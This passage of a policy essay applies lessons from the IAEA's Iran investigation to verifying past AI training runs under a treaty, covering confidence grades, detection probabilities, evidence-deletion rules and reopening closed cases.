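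It is unclear whether 3 per cent is achievable. Baker and colleagues expect significant error bars, because a chip may use anything from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of its theoretical capacity, depending on the work. They cite Meta's report that throughput varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day during Llama 3's training. That variation alone is larger than the share a run of 10²⁵ would take in the example, although inspectors could correct for some of it if they recorded temperatures.

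Inspectors also have to assume how efficiently an operator works. If they assume too low an efficiency, an efficient operator finishes its declared work early and has uncounted spare hours. If they assume too high an efficiency, an honest but inefficient operator cannot explain where its time went. Baker and colleagues recommend assuming high efficiency and offering operators technical help to reach it. This is sensible for current monitoring, but it doesn't help an operator who has to explain inefficient work from five years ago.

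In one respect, the AI problem is harder than the nuclear one. The Agency could measure the uranium from the Tehran laboratory again, but nobody can remeasure a past hour of computing. Inspectors could rerun parts of a declared job, as Yonadav Shavit outlined for training in 2023, but only if the operator had kept the code, data and intermediate results. Any error in the original power readings would remain in the record permanently.

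### Rating allegations separately

The Iranian case suggests five choices for anyone designing a system to judge past AI training runs. Baker and colleagues offer support for parts of these inferences, but do not propose them as a way of judging past runs.

Inspectors could rate each allegation separately instead of calling the whole file "overall, credible". In an AI case, they might have good evidence that a state had hidden 20,000 chips, weaker evidence that those chips had trained a model, and only one informant's word that the model exceeded the limit. Separate ratings would show that the evidence gets weaker at each step.

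Judgments of past illicit AI training should also include a separate rating of who was responsible, a question the Agency left open in its overall assessment of Iran. A cloud company may own the chips, a customer may train the model, and the government may know nothing about it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies and governments to report violations, so that failing to report one they should have noticed would count as a sign of complicity. Inspectors could check years later who had reported what, though a government that had simply been incompetent would also look guilty.

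The main argument against rating each piece of evidence separately is that dual-use evidence means little in isolation, which was also the argument for assessing the Iranian file "as a whole". Chip purchases, high power use and a team of specialists each have an ordinary explanation, so an accused state could dismiss them one at a time. Inspectors could answer this by also rating the evidence in combination, provided they explain which pieces share a source.

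That condition would matter for AI. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification, including whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. But these three all depend partly on the same people being willing to talk or unable to hide what they know. If a state has kept a project to a small, loyal group, all three could fail together, so three reassuring results might be little stronger evidence than one.

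### Publishing defined grades of confidence

Inspectors could also define their confidence terms in advance, which the Agency did not do for phrases such as "assesses that". For AI, they might report high confidence that a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP but only low confidence that it exceeded 10²⁵. Governments could then see whether the doubt mattered for deciding if the run exceeded the legal limit.

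Defined confidence grades would not prevent misuse, as the reaction to the 2007 American estimate on Iran showed. A more serious objection is that the inspectors would have no track record. Nobody has ever confirmed an illicit training run, so nobody knows how often a "high confidence" judgement would be right. A precise grade might then give a guess more authority than it deserves, and governments would have a reason to press for a higher or lower one.

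On balance the grades are worth having, because they would let outsiders build that track record. Without them, nobody can tell whether the Agency was overconfident about the findings on Iran that later weakened. Inspectors could reduce the risk of false precision by giving a range and stating what evidence would change their minds. Baker and colleagues accept that verification never gives complete certainty, and give 90 per cent as an example of a level inspectors might consider sufficient.

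### Stating how likely each check was to find a breach

When inspectors find nothing, they could state how likely they would have been to find something. The Agency gave no such estimate for the samples from the refurbished building at Parchin.

Baker and colleagues explain that a state that wants to cheat on AI rules will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would detect undeclared work in a known data centre 90 per cent of the time, but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time. The inspectors initially put the chance that the state cheated at 20 per cent, and then every check comes back clean.

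In this illustrative calculation, if the state would have used the known data centre, the probability of illicit training falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2 per cent. If it would have used a hidden one, the probability falls only to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.80), or about 15 per cent. A report that gave only the first figure would make the state look far more innocent than the evidence justified. A cautious reader would use the second figure unless there was reason to think the state could not have hidden a data centre.

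Publishing detection rates would show the next violator which check to avoid. Inspectors could give the detailed figures to governments in confidence and publish only broad bands, though any state on the governing body would still see the details. Reliable figures also do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues think that most of the technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress, and they call for teams to attack proposed systems to find their weaknesses. These tests could also supply the missing detection rates. Until then, inspectors would sometimes have to report that they did not know the chance of detection.

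### Treating the destruction of evidence as a breach

Iran benefited from clearing the ground at Lavisan-Shian, because this was one reason the Agency stopped pursuing its questions there. An AI treaty could remove this advantage by making it a breach to destroy specified evidence, whether or not inspectors could prove an illicit training run had taken place.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a refusal to cooperate indicates a real violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could define refusal as a procedural violation. Extending this rule to deleting evidence is an inference from the Iran case. Deletion is probably more important than refusal for AI because it takes almost no effort.

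AI companies routinely delete data for good reasons. Privacy rules may require it, storage fills up, and some companies promise customers that they will keep nothing. A general ban on destroying evidence would therefore make nearly everyone guilty. The rule would have to list which records operators must keep, such as job histories and records of who used which chips, and for how long. Operators could also give inspectors a cryptographic hash of each record, a short code calculated from its contents. Inspectors could later use the hash to detect a missing or altered record without having read the original, but they could not use it to recover a lost one.

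A violator might still prefer to be caught deleting records if the penalty for deletion is much lighter than the penalty for an illicit run. But if the two penalties are equal, an operator who loses records through incompetence faces a disproportionate punishment. One compromise is to increase the penalty when the deletion follows a request from inspectors, as the work at Parchin did.

The rule would also need governments willing to apply it. In 2015 the Board already had grounds to criticise Iran over Parchin but closed the file instead. A separate breach would have made a finding easier, but would not have removed the political reasons for avoiding one.

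### Separating the finding from the verdict, and allowing it to be reopened

Iran's case already separated the technical finding from the political decision on paper, but the six powers had promised to seek closure of the issue before the Agency reached its conclusions. An AI treaty could require the technical body to answer a fixed question, such as whether a training run above the limit probably took place, and to publish the answer before governments negotiate over the consequences. Governments could still decide to do nothing, but they would have to do so with the finding already public.

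The MIRI draft shows how hard this separation could be to maintain. Scher and colleagues would make the United States and China, the two countries best able to carry out a large illicit training run, the first members of the Executive Council that governs the treaty. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. The draft also supports each country gathering its own information on the other, which protects both if the inspectorate is weak. But if the evidence came mainly from one rival's intelligence service, the dispute might soon resemble the one over the alleged studies documentation.

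A firm technical finding can also do harm, since it might wreck a deal or lead the accused state to expel the inspectors. For AI, inspectors could lose sight of current training in order to settle a dispute about an old run. The case for a firm finding is stronger when the state may still hold the illicit model, because the model could still be dangerous.

Baker and colleagues describe options for governments besides declaring a violation or closing the case. When the evidence is ambiguous, inspectors could ask for clarification, focus on the suspected organisation, use more intrusive methods, or demand a temporary shutdown of computing clusters. Partial penalties are another option. A shutdown is useful only if the violation is still going on. For a past training run, an investigation to find the model weights and the people who worked on them would be more useful.

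Finally, the treaty could let inspectors reopen a closed case, since important evidence may arrive late, as it did in Iran. This would be especially useful for AI if inspectors kept saved programs and could later examine them with better methods. But, as Iran's objections in the 2012 talks suggested, an accused state with no prospect of a final answer has less reason to cooperate.

A workable rule might end the state's duty to answer the old questions, but let inspectors reopen the case if they obtained evidence they did not have when it closed. The state would have some finality, but could not permanently protect itself by hiding evidence until the deadline. Governments would still argue over whether evidence was new, particularly if an intelligence service had held it back. The duty to preserve records would also have to continue after closure, because reopening a case would be pointless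 if operators had already deleted them.

Speed matters more in judging illicit AI training than it did in Iran, where thirteen years passed between the first public reports and the Board's decision to close the file. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier as chips and algorithms improve, and doubt that any treaty could indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before others acquire those capabilities. An inquiry that took thirteen years would be too late for that, although it might still deter the next government from trying.
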